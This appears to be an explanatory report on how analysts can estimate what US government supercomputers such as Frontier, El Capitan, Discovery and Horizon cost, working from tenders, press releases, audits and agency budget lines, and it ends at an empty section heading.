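# Estimating What Government Supercomputers Cost from Procurement and Budget Documents

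## How governments buy supercomputers and what they publish

Leadership supercomputers are the largest machines that governments buy for research, and they are among the most advanced in the world at solving scientific and engineering problems. The US Department of Energy, which owns many of them, took the term from a 2004 statute, according to its *Advanced Scientific Computing Research High Performance Computing and Networking Facilities Management Plan* (2012). Such a machine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the buyer seldom publishes the contract. Analysts have to work out the price from other documents about the purchase, whose figures differ in what they cover and how firm they are.

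A supercomputer consists of thousands of smaller computers, called nodes, that work together on one problem. Each node has its own operating system, its own memory and usually several processors. In recent machines, GPUs (graphics processing units) do most of the arithmetic. These chips carry out many simple calculations at once, and most chips sold for AI are GPUs or closely related chips. A fast network connects the nodes, which sit in cabinets, and a separate storage system holds the data. When the Department of Energy (2019) announced Frontier, a machine for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the planned design had more than 100 cabinets, four GPUs for every conventional processor and one network port for every GPU.

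Engineers state speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is, for example, adding or multiplying two numbers. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, a petaFLOP/s a thousand trillion and an exaFLOP/s a million trillion. The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Scientific simulation normally needs 64 bits, because small rounding errors build up over a long calculation. Neural network training can use less precise numbers, of 16 bits or fewer, which AI chips process many times faster. The same machine can therefore have two correct speeds that differ by a factor of ten. The *OLCF-6 Technical Requirements Document* (2024), part of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's tender for Frontier's successor, defines FLOPS as 64-bit unless the text gives another precision. AI companies usually quote speeds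 at 16 bits or fewer.

Peak performance is the theoretical maximum. Measured performance is what the machine achieves on a test, most often LINPACK, in which it solves a large system of linear equations. LINPACK is the basis of the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, noted in *High-Performance Computing* (2021) that owners report their own results, which the list's compilers try to verify but cannot guarantee. The choice of performance figure affects the estimated unit price. The Department expected Frontier to exceed 1.5 exaFLOP/s, without specifying whether it meant peak; in July 2024 Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave the machine's LINPACK result as 1.206 exaFLOP/s. An award of $600 million works out to $400 per teraFLOP/s using the first figure and about $500, roughly a quarter more, using the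 second.

### The stages of a purchase

The Department of Energy takes its projects through five formal approvals, the critical decisions CD-0 to CD-4, and for supercomputers it typically merges them into four. This section follows the purchase of Discovery, Frontier's successor, because Oak Ridge put so much of the tender online. Discovery will arrive in 2028, according to insideHPC's *OLCF Issues Call for Mod/Sim Proposals for Next-Gen ‘Discovery’ Supercomputer* (2026). For some of the later stages, the section must use El Capitan instead, a machine for nuclear weapons simulation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

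The first step is the mission need statement (CD-0), which describes what the existing machines cannot do. The Department treats the cost range at this stage as a rough order of magnitude and uses it to decide who has authority to approve the project. Oak Ridge summarized the need for Discovery in the technical requirements, without giving a price. It wrote that Frontier would be near the end of its life by 2028 and that the replacement had to fit the facility's utility and operations budget.

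A request for proposals (RFP) invites vendors to bid, and a short notice may precede it. The laboratories issued such a notice before the RFP that produced Frontier and El Capitan. It survives as SAM Daily's *CORAL-2 Acquisition* (2018), which gives delivery years but no dollar figure. When the RFP followed in April, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018) gave a range of $400 million to $600 million per system. The headline $1.8 billion is the total for three systems at the top of that range, but the Department was sure of only two, which would cost $800 million at the bottom of the range. The announcement did not specify whether the range included engineering, maintenance or site work. Some RFPs set a maximum price instead. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Solicitation Cover Letter* (2020), for a smaller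 climate machine the laboratory was buying on behalf of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, capped the price at $24.5 million with all options.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2024) posted the Discovery tender of July 2024 with twelve lettered attachments, including a price schedule, a draft lease and a draft subcontract for development work. Every price is blank in the draft subcontract, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *OLCF-6 Draft Non-Recurring Engineering Subcontract* (2024). But the laboratory attached a patent waiver to the draft, and the waiver's second page gives an estimated total purchase price of $500 million, with the caveat that the cost depends on, among other things, competition between vendors, supply chains and how much existing infrastructure the laboratory can reuse.

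Almost no information becomes public during vendor selection. Oak Ridge imposed a quiet period during which vendors could discuss the purchase with the laboratory only through one procurement manager, and the bids are confidential.

When the Department awards a contract, it issues a press release and internally approves the contract together with the project baseline (CD-2 and part of CD-3). The release for Frontier valued the contract at more than $600 million "for the system and technology development", so the figure includes engineering, but the Department did not say whether it includes maintenance or site work. The baseline is firmer but easy to misread. The Department's 2012 plan distinguished the total project cost from a total system cost, which also includes leases, finance charges and taxes. If a laboratory leases its machine, the total project cost can therefore exclude most of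 the hardware.

Development work often runs under a separate subcontract for non-recurring engineering, which is one-off work such as designing a new chip or network. For El Capitan, Livermore's operator awarded Cray a research and development subcontract in April 2019 and a build subcontract in July. Cray then had to build three pilot systems, each closer to the final design, and GAO reported that officials would use the results to decide whether to go ahead or terminate the contract. The new cost figure at this stage is the amount paid so far, which GAO's audit disclosed. Pilot machines may also be left out of the base price. NERSC (2024), the computing centre of the Berkeley laboratory, listed early access systems and test systems among the technical options in its tender for a machine there.

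The machine that arrives may differ from the one in the award announcement. Oak Ridge's requirements for Discovery include a meeting nine to twelve months before delivery, where the lab and the vendor settle the final configuration based on current technology and prices. After delivery, the machine undergoes acceptance tests: benchmarks, stability runs and deliberate failures. The approval that closes the project (CD-4) must include the final total project cost, compared with the original baseline. This is the best figure for the project's own spending, if an outsider can get it.

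Lease payments generally start only after acceptance. Oak Ridge leases its large machines, and in January 2026 it asked lenders about terms for Discovery. The notice, reposted as BidBanana's *Financing Options for Supercomputer Hardware at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2026), gives a hardware value or financing amount of roughly $350 million to $450 million, over about five years. That is less than the $500 million figure from 2024, but the older figure is a total purchase price and the newer one is only the amount to be financed. Neither document shows whether development work explains the gap.

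Once the machine is running, its cost appears in the agency's yearly budget justification, which explains the agency's request to the legislature. The Department acknowledged in 2012 that its submissions to Congress did not separate project budgets from operating budgets. Discovery's vendor must also support the machine for five years from acceptance, and may include that support in the system price or quote it as separate yearly options. Retiring a machine produces no new price, and by then the paperwork for its successor is usually years old. According to GAO's list, Livermore's Sequoia ran from 2012 to 2020, and Roadrunner at Los Alamos only from 2009 to 2013.

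### Why the contract is usually missing

The US government owns these laboratories but has companies and universities run them under management and operating contracts. This type of contract dates back to the Manhattan Project, and only the Department of Energy uses it, according to the department's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025). A company called UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge. When the laboratory needs a supercomputer, UT-Battelle signs a subcontract with the vendor. A second repost of the Discovery notice, GovernmentContracts.us' *Financing Options for Supercomputer Hardware at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2026), lists UT-Battelle as the buying office. Such a purchase is not legally a federal procurement, and the federal purchasing rules do not apply to it directly.

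Under the Department's standard clause on *Access to and ownership of records* (2024), the operator therefore owns the records of its procurement actions, with some exceptions. The Department's disclosure rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public inspection in an electronic format and policy on contractor records* (2022), covers records that a contract makes the property of the government, so most procurement files fall outside it. Even a government-owned record, if it has commercial value, becomes public only when the government holds it and no exemption applies, according to the wording posted in December 2025 on CustomsMobile, a site that reposts regulations. The Department deleted the list of contractor-owned records by mistake in a revision that took effect in December 2024 and restored it the following July, according to FR Tracker (2025).

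Commercial secrecy is a second barrier. A vendor that gives one laboratory a large discount does not want its other customers to know. In the climate tender, Oak Ridge National Laboratory promised to treat every properly marked page of a bid as proprietary. It also warned bidders that it might disclose unmarked data, and that some procurement information could become public under the Freedom of Information Act. A request under that act could succeed, but it probably would not.

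Two sets of reporting rules cover subcontracts. The Department of Energy's *Management and Operating Contractor Subcontract Reporting* (2017) requires operators to report their first-tier subcontracts, the ones they award directly, to a departmental system that supplies data to the Small Business Administration. Operators do not report classified subcontracts or long-term supply arrangements that serve several contracts at once, and the Department kept the exclusion for supply arrangements in its clause on the *Small business subcontracting plan* (2024). The other set of rules is government-wide. The University of California's contract to run Berkeley Lab includes the federal clause on reporting first-tier subcontract awards, and reports under that clause appear on a public spending website with the vendor's name, the date, the amount and a brief description. The site is worth searching because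 an entry can confirm a total. However, the entry will not show how the total divides between chips, engineering and maintenance, and an amount entered at award may miss options that the laboratory takes up later.

The government may inspect and audit all of the operator's records, so audits are unusually useful to outsiders. GAO's report on El Capitan, for example, includes contract ceilings and a payment total, which press releases rarely do.

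### Request, appropriation, obligation and payment

Even a published figure can mean four different things. A request is what an agency asks the legislature for. An appropriation is what the legislature grants by law. An obligation is a legal commitment to spend, which arises when the agency signs a contract or adds money to one, and a payment is cash that leaves the government's account. Suppose an agency buys a machine at a fixed price of $200 million, and in the first year Congress grants less than the agency wanted (all figures in millions of dollars):

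| Year | Request | Appropriation | Obligation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 130 |
| Total | 210 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

By the end of the second year, the agency has requested $120 million, received $110 million, obligated $100 million and paid $30 million for a $200 million machine. The requests add up to more than the price because the agency asks again in year 3 for the $10 million it did not get in year 1. With a lease, the last column would show little or nothing until acceptance, then about five years of instalments with interest.

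Real purchases show the same spread. By August 2020, thirteen months after the build subcontract was awarded, the government had paid El Capitan's vendor $11.3 million, for 10 of 105 milestones. Oak Ridge's draft subcontract for Discovery has one blank for the total price and another for the sum "currently allotted and available for payment", and anyone who found only the second figure would underestimate the price. A tender can even come before the funding. Nextgov's *DOE commits to more exascale* (2018) reported that no money was yet available for the machines in that year's $1.8 billion tender. Oak Ridge Today noted that the budget request then before Congress included $636 million for exascale computing, but that sum was for research, development and design across the programme, so it could not be used to work out the price of one machine.

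### Why AI forecasters want these figures

People who forecast AI progress need to know how much computation a dollar buys and how quickly spending on the largest machines can grow. Until the early 2020s, public supercomputers were among the largest computers in existence and were the best documented, with dates, speeds and at least approximate prices recorded over decades. Companies now own most of the computing power for AI, but the public record is still the longest series for checking estimates of what their machines cost.

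## What counts as the acquisition cost: hardware, engineering and maintenance

The cost of a supercomputer has several parts, and published prices differ in which parts they include. Before comparing two machines, an analyst has to add or remove parts until both prices cover the same things. For a machine that the buyer pays for in cash, the whole sum is:

Total cost of ownership = H + E + M + S + P + L

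H is the hardware: chips, servers, network and storage. E is non-recurring engineering, M is maintenance and other vendor support over the machine's life, and S is site preparation, such as new power lines and cooling pipes. P is electricity and L is the buyer's own staff. A lease adds interest, and some purchases incur sales tax.

Hardware cost means H alone. Acquisition cost is what the buyer pays to obtain a working machine. It always includes H, but people differ on whether to add E, M and S, so the figure means little unless its author says which of them it includes. The table applies these definitions to an invented machine with a five-year life. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

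| Part | Amount | Hardware cost | Acquisition cost | Total cost of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (H) | 400 | yes | yes | yes |
| Engineering (E) | 50 | no | must be stated | yes |
| Maintenance (M) | 100 | no | must be stated | yes |
| Site preparation (S) | 50 | no | must be stated | yes |
| Electricity (P) | 75 | no | no | yes |
| Staff (L) | 75 | no | no | yes |
| Total | 750 | 400 | 400 to 600 | 750 |

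This machine has at least five correct prices. The hardware costs $400 million. The build contract is worth $500 million because the vendor bundles five years of support with the hardware. The figure would be $550 million in a press release that adds the development work, and $600 million in a project budget that also includes site work. The total cost of ownership is $750 million, nearly twice the hardware cost.

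Buyers also list the costs they count, and their lists can differ. In the *OLCF-6 Draft Technical Requirements Document*, an early version of the requirements for Discovery, Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned to judge bids on total cost of ownership, including costs such as the system, engineering, leasing, and power and cooling. In the same paragraph, it mentioned a lifetime funding limit that also had to cover site preparation, maintenance and operations. Location affected the cost too. If a vendor offered to run the machine in a data centre outside Tennessee, the laboratory would have to pay 9.75% sales tax, which would add almost $49 million to the cost of a $500 million service.

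Electricity costs less than the hardware, but it is not negligible. Each of the two halls that Oak Ridge offered for Discovery could supply 30 megawatts. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, drawing that much power around the clock would cost about $18 million a year, or $92 million over five years. The actual bill should be lower, since a machine rarely draws all the power its building can supply.

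A supercomputer's contract price can include some site preparation, depending on what the vendor has to supply. Under the draft, the vendor provides the power cable from each cabinet to an overhead box, and the laboratory provides the box. If the machine needs more cooling or other environmental control than the hall offers, the vendor must supply that equipment under its own contract.

Studies of AI computing often use the narrowest measure, hardware cost alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 AI chips, cost $7 billion. Comparing such a figure with a government contract that includes engineering and support makes the government's machine look more expensive than it is.

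### Separating the engineering

Engineering costs are easiest to exclude when the buyer pays for engineering under a separate contract, as Livermore did for El Capitan and Oak Ridge planned to do for Discovery. The early draft of Discovery's requirements put the development subcontract at roughly 10% of the system budget. The final requirements of July 2024 kept the separate subcontract but gave no percentage.

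The total cost is uncertain even when engineering's percentage share is known. The patent waiver that puts Discovery's purchase price at $500 million mentions a development subcontract "if needed", but it is unclear whether the price includes it. If it does, engineering accounts for about $50 million, leaving about $450 million for everything else. If it doesn't, the buyer pays about $550 million in total.

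The analyst also needs to know what the buyer calls engineering. Oak Ridge asked for work that went beyond the products a vendor was already planning, and it did not want to pay for filling gaps in a vendor's own design. The vendor's ordinary development costs therefore stay in the hardware price, as they do for any product. But the development subcontract also includes a "center of excellence", in which the vendor's experts help adapt scientific programs to the new machine from contract signing until two years after acceptance. This work is closer to user support than to chip design, and it mostly benefits the users of that one machine.

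Vendors may pay part of the development cost. Under the Discovery waiver, a vendor that bears at least 40% of the cost of its subcontract can keep the patent rights to its inventions. A draft subcontract that Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared in June 2024 had separate blanks for the two parties' shares, and assigned 60% of any later price increase to the laboratory and 40% to the vendor. The July version left the price-sharing clause empty. If a vendor bears 40%, the government pays $50 million for about $83 million of work. Only the $50 million belongs in the government's acquisition cost, so it matters whether a published figure covers the government's payment or the full cost of the work.

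Some engineering costs do not appear in any machine's contract. In June 2017 the Department of Energy (2017) announced PathForward, a programme that paid six companies $258 million over three years for research towards the first US exascale computers, machines capable of at least one exaFLOP/s. The companies were AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA. They had to cover at least 40% of their project costs, which brought the total to at least $430 million. The money funded work on memory, networks, reliability and energy efficiency, and the Department did not assign it to particular machines.

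The three exascale machines that followed were Frontier, El Capitan, and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Splitting the public money equally would add $86 million to the cost of each, or about 14% for Frontier, whose contract was more than $600 million. Charging the whole programme to Frontier because it came first would add 43%. Neither method is clearly right, because IBM and NVIDIA did not supply the main processors for any of the three machines, and all six companies could use what they learned in commercial products.

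How to treat shared engineering costs depends on the purpose of the estimate. An analyst estimating the price of a second, identical machine should leave them out, because the buyer would not pay them again. An analyst adding up government spending should count them once, on a separate line. An analyst estimating the full cost of one machine has to divide them among the machines that benefited, either equally or in proportion to hardware cost. For a programme as broad as PathForward, a separate line is probably best, since any division would be close to arbitrary.

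The most common mistake is to count shared engineering twice. Suppose a government pays $100 million to develop a new processor and network, which two laboratories use in machines A and B. Each machine's hardware costs another $400 million, and each laboratory announces a $500 million system, "including technology development". Both announcements are defensible, but an analyst who adds them gets $1,000 million, although the government spent only $900 million. The table compares the options, in millions of dollars.

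| Treatment of the $100 million | Machine A | Machine B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it for both machines | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Charge it all to A | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Split it equally | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Leave it out | 400 | 400 | 800 |

Charging it all to A gives the right total but can distort a trend. If B arrives two years after A, the price appears to have fallen by 20%, although the hardware cost the same. An equal split avoids this. The analyst can check any method by comparing the sum of the machines' assigned costs with the sum of the contracts.

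Warning signs of double counting include a joint tender, a common vendor and development work that began before either build contract. Laboratories that paid nothing for the development work can also receive its results. For example, the draft subcontract for Discovery allows Oak Ridge to share the vendor's deliverables with a list of other national laboratories.

A similar problem arises when one contract buys two machines. The trade publication The Next Platform compiled four decades of supercomputer prices in *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too*. It divided a $290 million contract between ASCI Purple and BlueGene/L "along the lines that make sense to us", and did the same for the later machines Summit and Sierra. It also warned that its contract prices include software development, external storage and services, and that some may include a later upgrade. The split greatly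 affects the estimated price of each machine. An equal split of the $290 million gives $145 million each, but moving $50 million from one machine to the other makes one about twice as expensive as the other. For a study of long-run trends, it may be better to enter the pair as a single purchase, with the combined price and the combined speed.

### Separating the maintenance

Oak Ridge National Laboratory wanted five years of round-the-clock maintenance support for Discovery, with a response within four hours. The vendor must also keep enough spare parts on site for at least a month of repairs and restock them throughout the five years. Some of the maintenance money therefore buys hardware, but these replacement parts don't make the machine faster.

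According to the list of options in the final requirements, the system price "should include" this support, but the chapter on maintenance also allows separate yearly prices. Two vendors could therefore follow the requirements and quote system prices that differ by the price of five years of support. Oak Ridge also asked for separate prices for years six and seven. These would show an analyst what a year of support costs even when the first five years are bundled into the system price, but vendors would give them in their confidential bids.

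Without a quoted price, the analyst has to assume an annual rate, expressed as a share of the hardware cost. If B is the bundled price, r the annual rate and n the number of years, then:

B = H × (1 + r × n), so H = B ÷ (1 + r × n)

If a bundled price of $500 million includes five years of support at an assumed 5% of the hardware cost per year, the hardware cost is $500 million ÷ 1.25, or $400 million. Support costs the remaining $100 million, or $20 million a year. Taking 25% off the bundled price would give a hardware cost of $375 million, which is too low because the rate applies to the hardware cost.

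The 5% is only an illustration, and the answer is sensitive to it:

| Assumed annual rate | Hardware cost ($ million) | Five years of support ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 435 | 65 |
| 5% | 400 | 100 |
| 8% | 357 | 143 |
| 10% | 333 | 167 |

A range of rates therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single rate. Warranties add to that uncertainty. If the hardware price already covers repairs in the first year, the buyer pays for only four years of support, and at 5% the estimated hardware cost rises to $417 million.

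The same steps give a rough estimate for Discovery. If the $500 million purchase price includes both engineering and five years of support, taking off 10% for engineering leaves $450 million, and removing support at 5% a year leaves $360 million. This is within the range of $350 million to $450 million that Oak Ridge gave lenders in January 2026, but the match is weak evidence for the assumptions because the range is wide enough to also include $450 million, the price with support left in. The purchase price and the lenders' range are also a year and a half apart, and Oak Ridge may have changed the machine in between.

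### A weather agency's ten-year service contract

Instead of buying a computer, an agency can pay a company to provide computing for a number of years, while the company owns the machine and often the building. Oak Ridge was open to this for Discovery, and its tender listed a draft cloud service agreement alongside the draft lease. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *OLCF-6 Technical Requirements Document Version Change Comparison* (2024) required companies whose service price included maintenance to say so in their price proposals and to give a service price for years six and seven. That price is a poor guide to the cost of maintenance, since it can also include power, space and staff.

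Weather agencies are a hard case because they need forecasts every day and cannot wait for repairs. They may want a second machine as a backup, and over ten years they will probably want newer hardware. Suppose an agency signs a ten-year, $400 million service contract with a company that provides two identical machines in its own halls and replaces both after five years. These figures are invented and ignore the company's profit.

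If space, power and staff cost the company $15 million a year, they take $150 million of the $400 million over ten years. The remaining $250 million covers four machines, two in each generation, or $62.5 million per machine with its support. If support costs 5% of the hardware cost each year for five years, the hardware for each machine costs $50 million. A news report about a "$400 million supercomputer" would overstate that cost by a factor of eight.

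The price of a service contract is close to the total cost of ownership, although the agency still pays its own staff. That price is usually a loose upper bound on the hardware cost. By contrast, Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned a fixed-price subcontract for the climate machine it was buying for the US weather agency, and the $24.5 million cap is a much tighter bound on the hardware cost.

Prices for commercial cloud computing have the same drawback. Dan Stanzione directs the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) at the University of Texas at Austin, which runs the US National Science Foundation's largest machines. In *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (2026), he estimated that replacing the centre with cloud services would cost the university $400 million to $500 million a year. The centre's research spending the year before was a little over $100 million. Stanzione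 has an interest in the comparison, but even if the gap is half as large, a cloud price would be a bad estimate of what the machines cost to buy.

### Construction and operations awards in Texas

The National Science Foundation funds building a machine separately from running it, which makes its awards easier to interpret than most. UT Austin's *New Texas Supercomputer to Push the Frontiers of Science* (2018) reports that the foundation gave TACC $60 million in 2018 for the "acquisition and deployment" of Frontera. This is an acquisition cost in the ordinary sense because it pays for obtaining the machine and getting it to work. It is probably close to the hardware cost, although the announcement does not itemize installation or vendor support.

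For Horizon, Frontera's successor, the published figure is the price of a national facility with the computer at its centre. In July 2024, UT Austin's *Texas Advanced Computing Center to Lead Groundbreaking NSF Computing Facility* (2024) announced an initial investment of $457 million "for construction". The National Science Foundation's *Leadership-Class Computing Facility (LCCF)*, part of its budget request for 2026, gives a total project cost of $457.45 million. Besides the computer, that total covers four science centres at other institutions, a visitor centre, an education programme, networking equipment, a prototype system and an allowance for risk.

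The construction cost excludes operations, which the agency expects to cost about $40 million a year for five years, with a possible renewal for another five. Including operations brings the total to about $657 million over five years of operation, or $857 million over ten. The agency estimates that disposal will add no cost, because the hall will go back to its owner, the data centre company Sabey. The university would keep the computer and find another use for it.

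*If NSF Snoozes, Then TACC's "Horizon" Supercomputer Loses*, published in The Next Platform, says that the $457 million includes money for operations and facilities, and that the machine's share is unclear. The agency's own request is a better source on operations, and it lists them separately. But the machine's share is still unclear because the request does not divide the construction figure further. That figure is therefore an upper bound on Horizon's hardware cost.

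The $40 million a year also helps check assumed maintenance rates. It is nearly 9% of the project cost, but it covers staff and other running costs as well as maintenance. Stanzione expects Horizon to draw about 13 megawatts, and at $70 per megawatt-hour the electricity alone would cost about $8 million a year. Vendor support should therefore be well below 9% of the project cost, unless the project paid for some of it in advance from the construction money. The rate could be higher as a share of the hardware cost, which is smaller than the project cost.

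In February 2026, The Daily Texan's *NSF awards University nearly half million dollars to contribute to supercomputer project* (2026) reported that the project had received $247 million, with $72 million to come from the agency in the 2026 fiscal year. The headline's "half million" is an error for "half a billion". The $247 million is what the project had received by then, not the full cost of construction, let alone the full price. In July, TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) announced that early operations of the machine would begin soon.

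Mixing up definitions of cost can hide most of the technical progress between Frontera and Horizon. Frontera's $60 million bought a peak of about 39 petaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision, or roughly $1,540 per teraFLOP/s. Stanzione expects about 300 petaFLOP/s from Horizon. Its full $457 million project cost, which includes a visitor centre and four science centres, comes to about $1,525 per teraFLOP/s, almost the same as Frontera's figure seven years earlier. If hardware makes up half of that, which is only a guess, Horizon's hardware costs about $760 per teraFLOP/s, half as much as Frontera's.

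## Reading the cost of a machine out of agency budgets

The National Science Foundation gives Horizon's project its own budget entry. The Department of Energy seldom does this for the supercomputers at its science laboratories, so an analyst has to find their cost in the budgets of the computing centres that run them.

The capital equipment table is a misleading guide to what a machine costs, though it is the obvious place to look. In its *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which covers October 2026 to September 2027, the Department of Energy requests $5 million for capital equipment and lists no major items, its term for equipment projects above $10 million. Yet it expects two large machines to enter their delivery phase that year: Discovery at Oak Ridge, with an estimated purchase price of $500 million, and Doudna, a Dell and NVIDIA system for NERSC.

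The previous generation of machines is just as hard to find in that table. NERSC's Perlmutter, Oak Ridge's Frontier and Argonne's Aurora all arrived between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Capital equipment for the whole science computing programme came to about $52 million over those five years, less than a tenth of Frontier's contract value.

In its FY 2023 budget justification, the Department of Energy explained that it pays for exascale machines out of the operating budgets of the facilities that house them. Lease instalments are a running cost, like electricity bills. The Department's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* uses the phrase "non-capital high performance computing" when describing the equipment for a planned data centre.

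### The facility lines

Each of the three computing centres has one line in the budget. "Enacted" means the amount Congress appropriated, and the figures are in millions of dollars.

| Facility | FY 2026 enacted | FY 2027 request | Main machine | Upgrade project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 275.0 | 265.0 | Frontier | OLCF-6 (Discovery) |
| Argonne | 238.0 | 225.0 | Aurora | ALCF-4 |
| NERSC | 154.3 | 151.0 | Perlmutter | NERSC-10 (Doudna) |
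| Total | 667.3 | 641.0 | | |

All three lines pay for staff, user support, power and space, and for maintaining software from the Exascale Computing Project, a research programme that prepared scientific software for the new machines. Oak Ridge's line also includes maintenance and access to commercial quantum computers. Argonne's includes a collection of experimental AI hardware and, in FY 2027, new AI computing platforms for the American Science Cloud, a departmental project to link data and computing. NERSC's includes exploratory work on AI and quantum computing.

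The words "system leases" are the main clue that a budget line also pays for the computer itself. They appear in the description of NERSC's line and in a joint description of the Oak Ridge and Argonne lines. The Department does not give separate amounts for leases, power or staff, so readers cannot tell how much of each line goes to leases.

The requested amounts for all three facilities are lower than in FY 2026, although two of them are about to receive new machines. Lease payments start only after acceptance, so costs need not be high in the year of delivery.

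Some of the Department's machines are not in these lines. Livermore's, including El Capitan, are in the National Nuclear Security Administration's separate budget, and another office manages the supercomputers the Department is building in partnership with companies.

### An upper bound and a tighter estimate

An analyst can put an upper bound on a machine's cost by adding up the facility's budget line over all the years in which the facility was paying for the machine. The machine cannot have cost more than this total, provided that those years include every payment and no other part of the government contributed.

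This bound is loose because most facilities spend a lot on other things. Subtracting the cost of a normal year's operations gives a tighter estimate:

Upper bound = B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ

Estimate = (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ) − n × O

B is the facility's budget in each year, n is the number of years, and O is what the facility would have spent in a year without the new machine. The remainder is an acquisition cost in the broadest sense, covering hardware, engineering and site preparation, plus any maintenance and lease interest the facility paid in those years.

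Unlike the sum, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose a facility receives $200 million a year for five years and normally spends $120 million a year on operations. The estimate is 5 × $80 million, or $400 million. But if higher wages and electricity prices raise annual operating costs by a further $5 million each year after the first, operations cost $50 million more than assumed over the five years, and the machine cost $350 million.

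Overlapping machines cause a similar error. Facilities usually keep the old computer running for a while after the new one arrives, so they pay to power and support both. The subtraction includes that extra spending in the new machine's price.

The estimate can also be too low if the "normal" year already includes payments for an older machine. For example, a facility might spend $100 million a year on operations and another $100 million leasing a computer, which it replaces every five years with a new one at the same price. Its budget would be $200 million every year, and an analyst who treated any of those years as normal would conclude that each new computer was free. O should therefore exclude all lease payments, but the budget does not show them separately.

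### Working out Frontier's cost

Frontier is a good test because the estimate can be checked against its announced contract value of more than $600 million. The best evidence for the normal year is *View from Germantown* (2019), a talk by Barbara Helland, the head of the science computing programme, to its advisory committee. It shows that $62.5 million of Oak Ridge's $162.5 million line in FY 2018 was for exascale computing, as was $100 million of its $199 million line in FY 2019. That leaves $100 million and $99 million for everything else, so $100 million is a reasonable first guess for O.

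The payment years are harder to choose. FY 2018 is a natural start because it is the earliest year for which Helland showed exascale money at Oak Ridge. FY 2023 is a possible end because it is the last year in which the Department of Energy mentioned system leases when describing Oak Ridge's own budget line. The table gives enacted amounts in millions of dollars. The first two come from Helland, the next two from the Department's *FY 2022 Congressional Budget Justification*, and the last two from the FY 2024 edition.

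| Fiscal year | Oak Ridge line | Normal year | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162.5 | 100 | 62.5 |
| 2019 | 199.0 | 100 | 99.0 |
| 2020 | 225.0 | 100 | 125.0 |
| 2021 | 228.1 | 100 | 128.1 |
| 2022 | 250.0 | 100 | 150.0 |
| 2023 | 255.0 | 100 | 155.0 |
| Total | 1,319.6 | 600 | 719.6 |

If these are the right years, Oak Ridge paid at most $1.32 billion for Frontier, roughly twice the $600 million contract value. The tighter estimate is about $720 million, 20% above the contract value, which seems plausible because the budget line also covered site preparation.

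However, much of the remainder may not have gone to hardware. About $415 million of it falls in fiscal years 2018 to 2021, before Oak Ridge had accepted the machine. The Department of Energy's *FY 2019 Advanced Scientific Computing Research Budget Request* lists planning, site preparation and non-recurring engineering as the uses of the facilities' exascale money. The Department's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2020 Congressional Budget Justification* (2019) adds test systems. The Department did not publish the split, so deriving a hardware cost from the $720 million requires further assumptions.

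### How much depends on the normal year

Over six years, every $10 million added to the normal year takes $60 million off the estimate. The choice of baseline year therefore matters a great deal (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Basis for the normal year | Normal year | Estimate for Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| FY 2019 line without exascale money | 99.0 | 726 |
| FY 2018 line without exascale money | 100.0 | 720 |
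| FY 2022 request without exascale money, highest possible value | 133.1 | 521 |
| Whole FY 2018 line | 162.5 | 345 |
| Whole FY 2019 line | 199.0 | 126 |

Spending on Frontier had already begun in FY 2018, so that year was not a normal one. Someone who had not seen Helland's figures might well use the whole FY 2018 line, because it is the last full year before the contract award. That would give $345 million, little more than half the contract value.

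The third row is derived from the Department of Energy's FY 2022 request, which included $275 million of exascale funding in the Oak Ridge and Argonne lines together, without dividing it between them. Argonne's whole line was $159 million, so at least $116 million of the exascale funding must have been in Oak Ridge's line. That line was $249.1 million, which leaves at most $133.1 million for everything else at Oak Ridge.

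Oak Ridge's other costs may therefore have risen by as much as a third after FY 2018. If they stayed at $100 million through FY 2019, rose in even steps to $133 million in FY 2022 and then levelled off, the estimate for Frontier falls to about $620 million. This is closer to the contract value, but the even steps are an assumption.

The Department of Energy's exascale label probably also covered some ordinary operations. In Helland's figures for FY 2019, the label applied to Argonne's entire line of $140 million, but the Department wrote that the same line also funded the operation of Theta, an older and much smaller machine. For FY 2023, the Department assigned $150 million of Argonne's $160 million request to the exascale effort, leaving only $10 million for all its other work. If the label also covered ordinary operations at Oak Ridge, a normal year there cost more than $100 million and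 the estimate of $720 million is too high.

Running two machines at once raises it further. Oak Ridge operated Summit, Frontier's predecessor, alongside Frontier, and the Department of Energy planned to retire Summit only at the end of 2024. The Exascale Computing Project set a limit of 20 to 30 megawatts for an exascale machine. At the assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, a constant load of that size costs $12 million to $18 million a year. Two years at that load would account for $25 million to $37 million of the $720 million.

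Lease payments on Summit could instead make the subtraction understate Frontier's cost. The $100 million left over in FY 2019 may include some of these payments. Once they ended, Oak Ridge could have spent the same money on Frontier without any increase in its budget, and the subtraction would not count that spending. The size of the error is unknown because the Department did not publish Summit's lease payments in these budgets.

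### How much depends on the payment years

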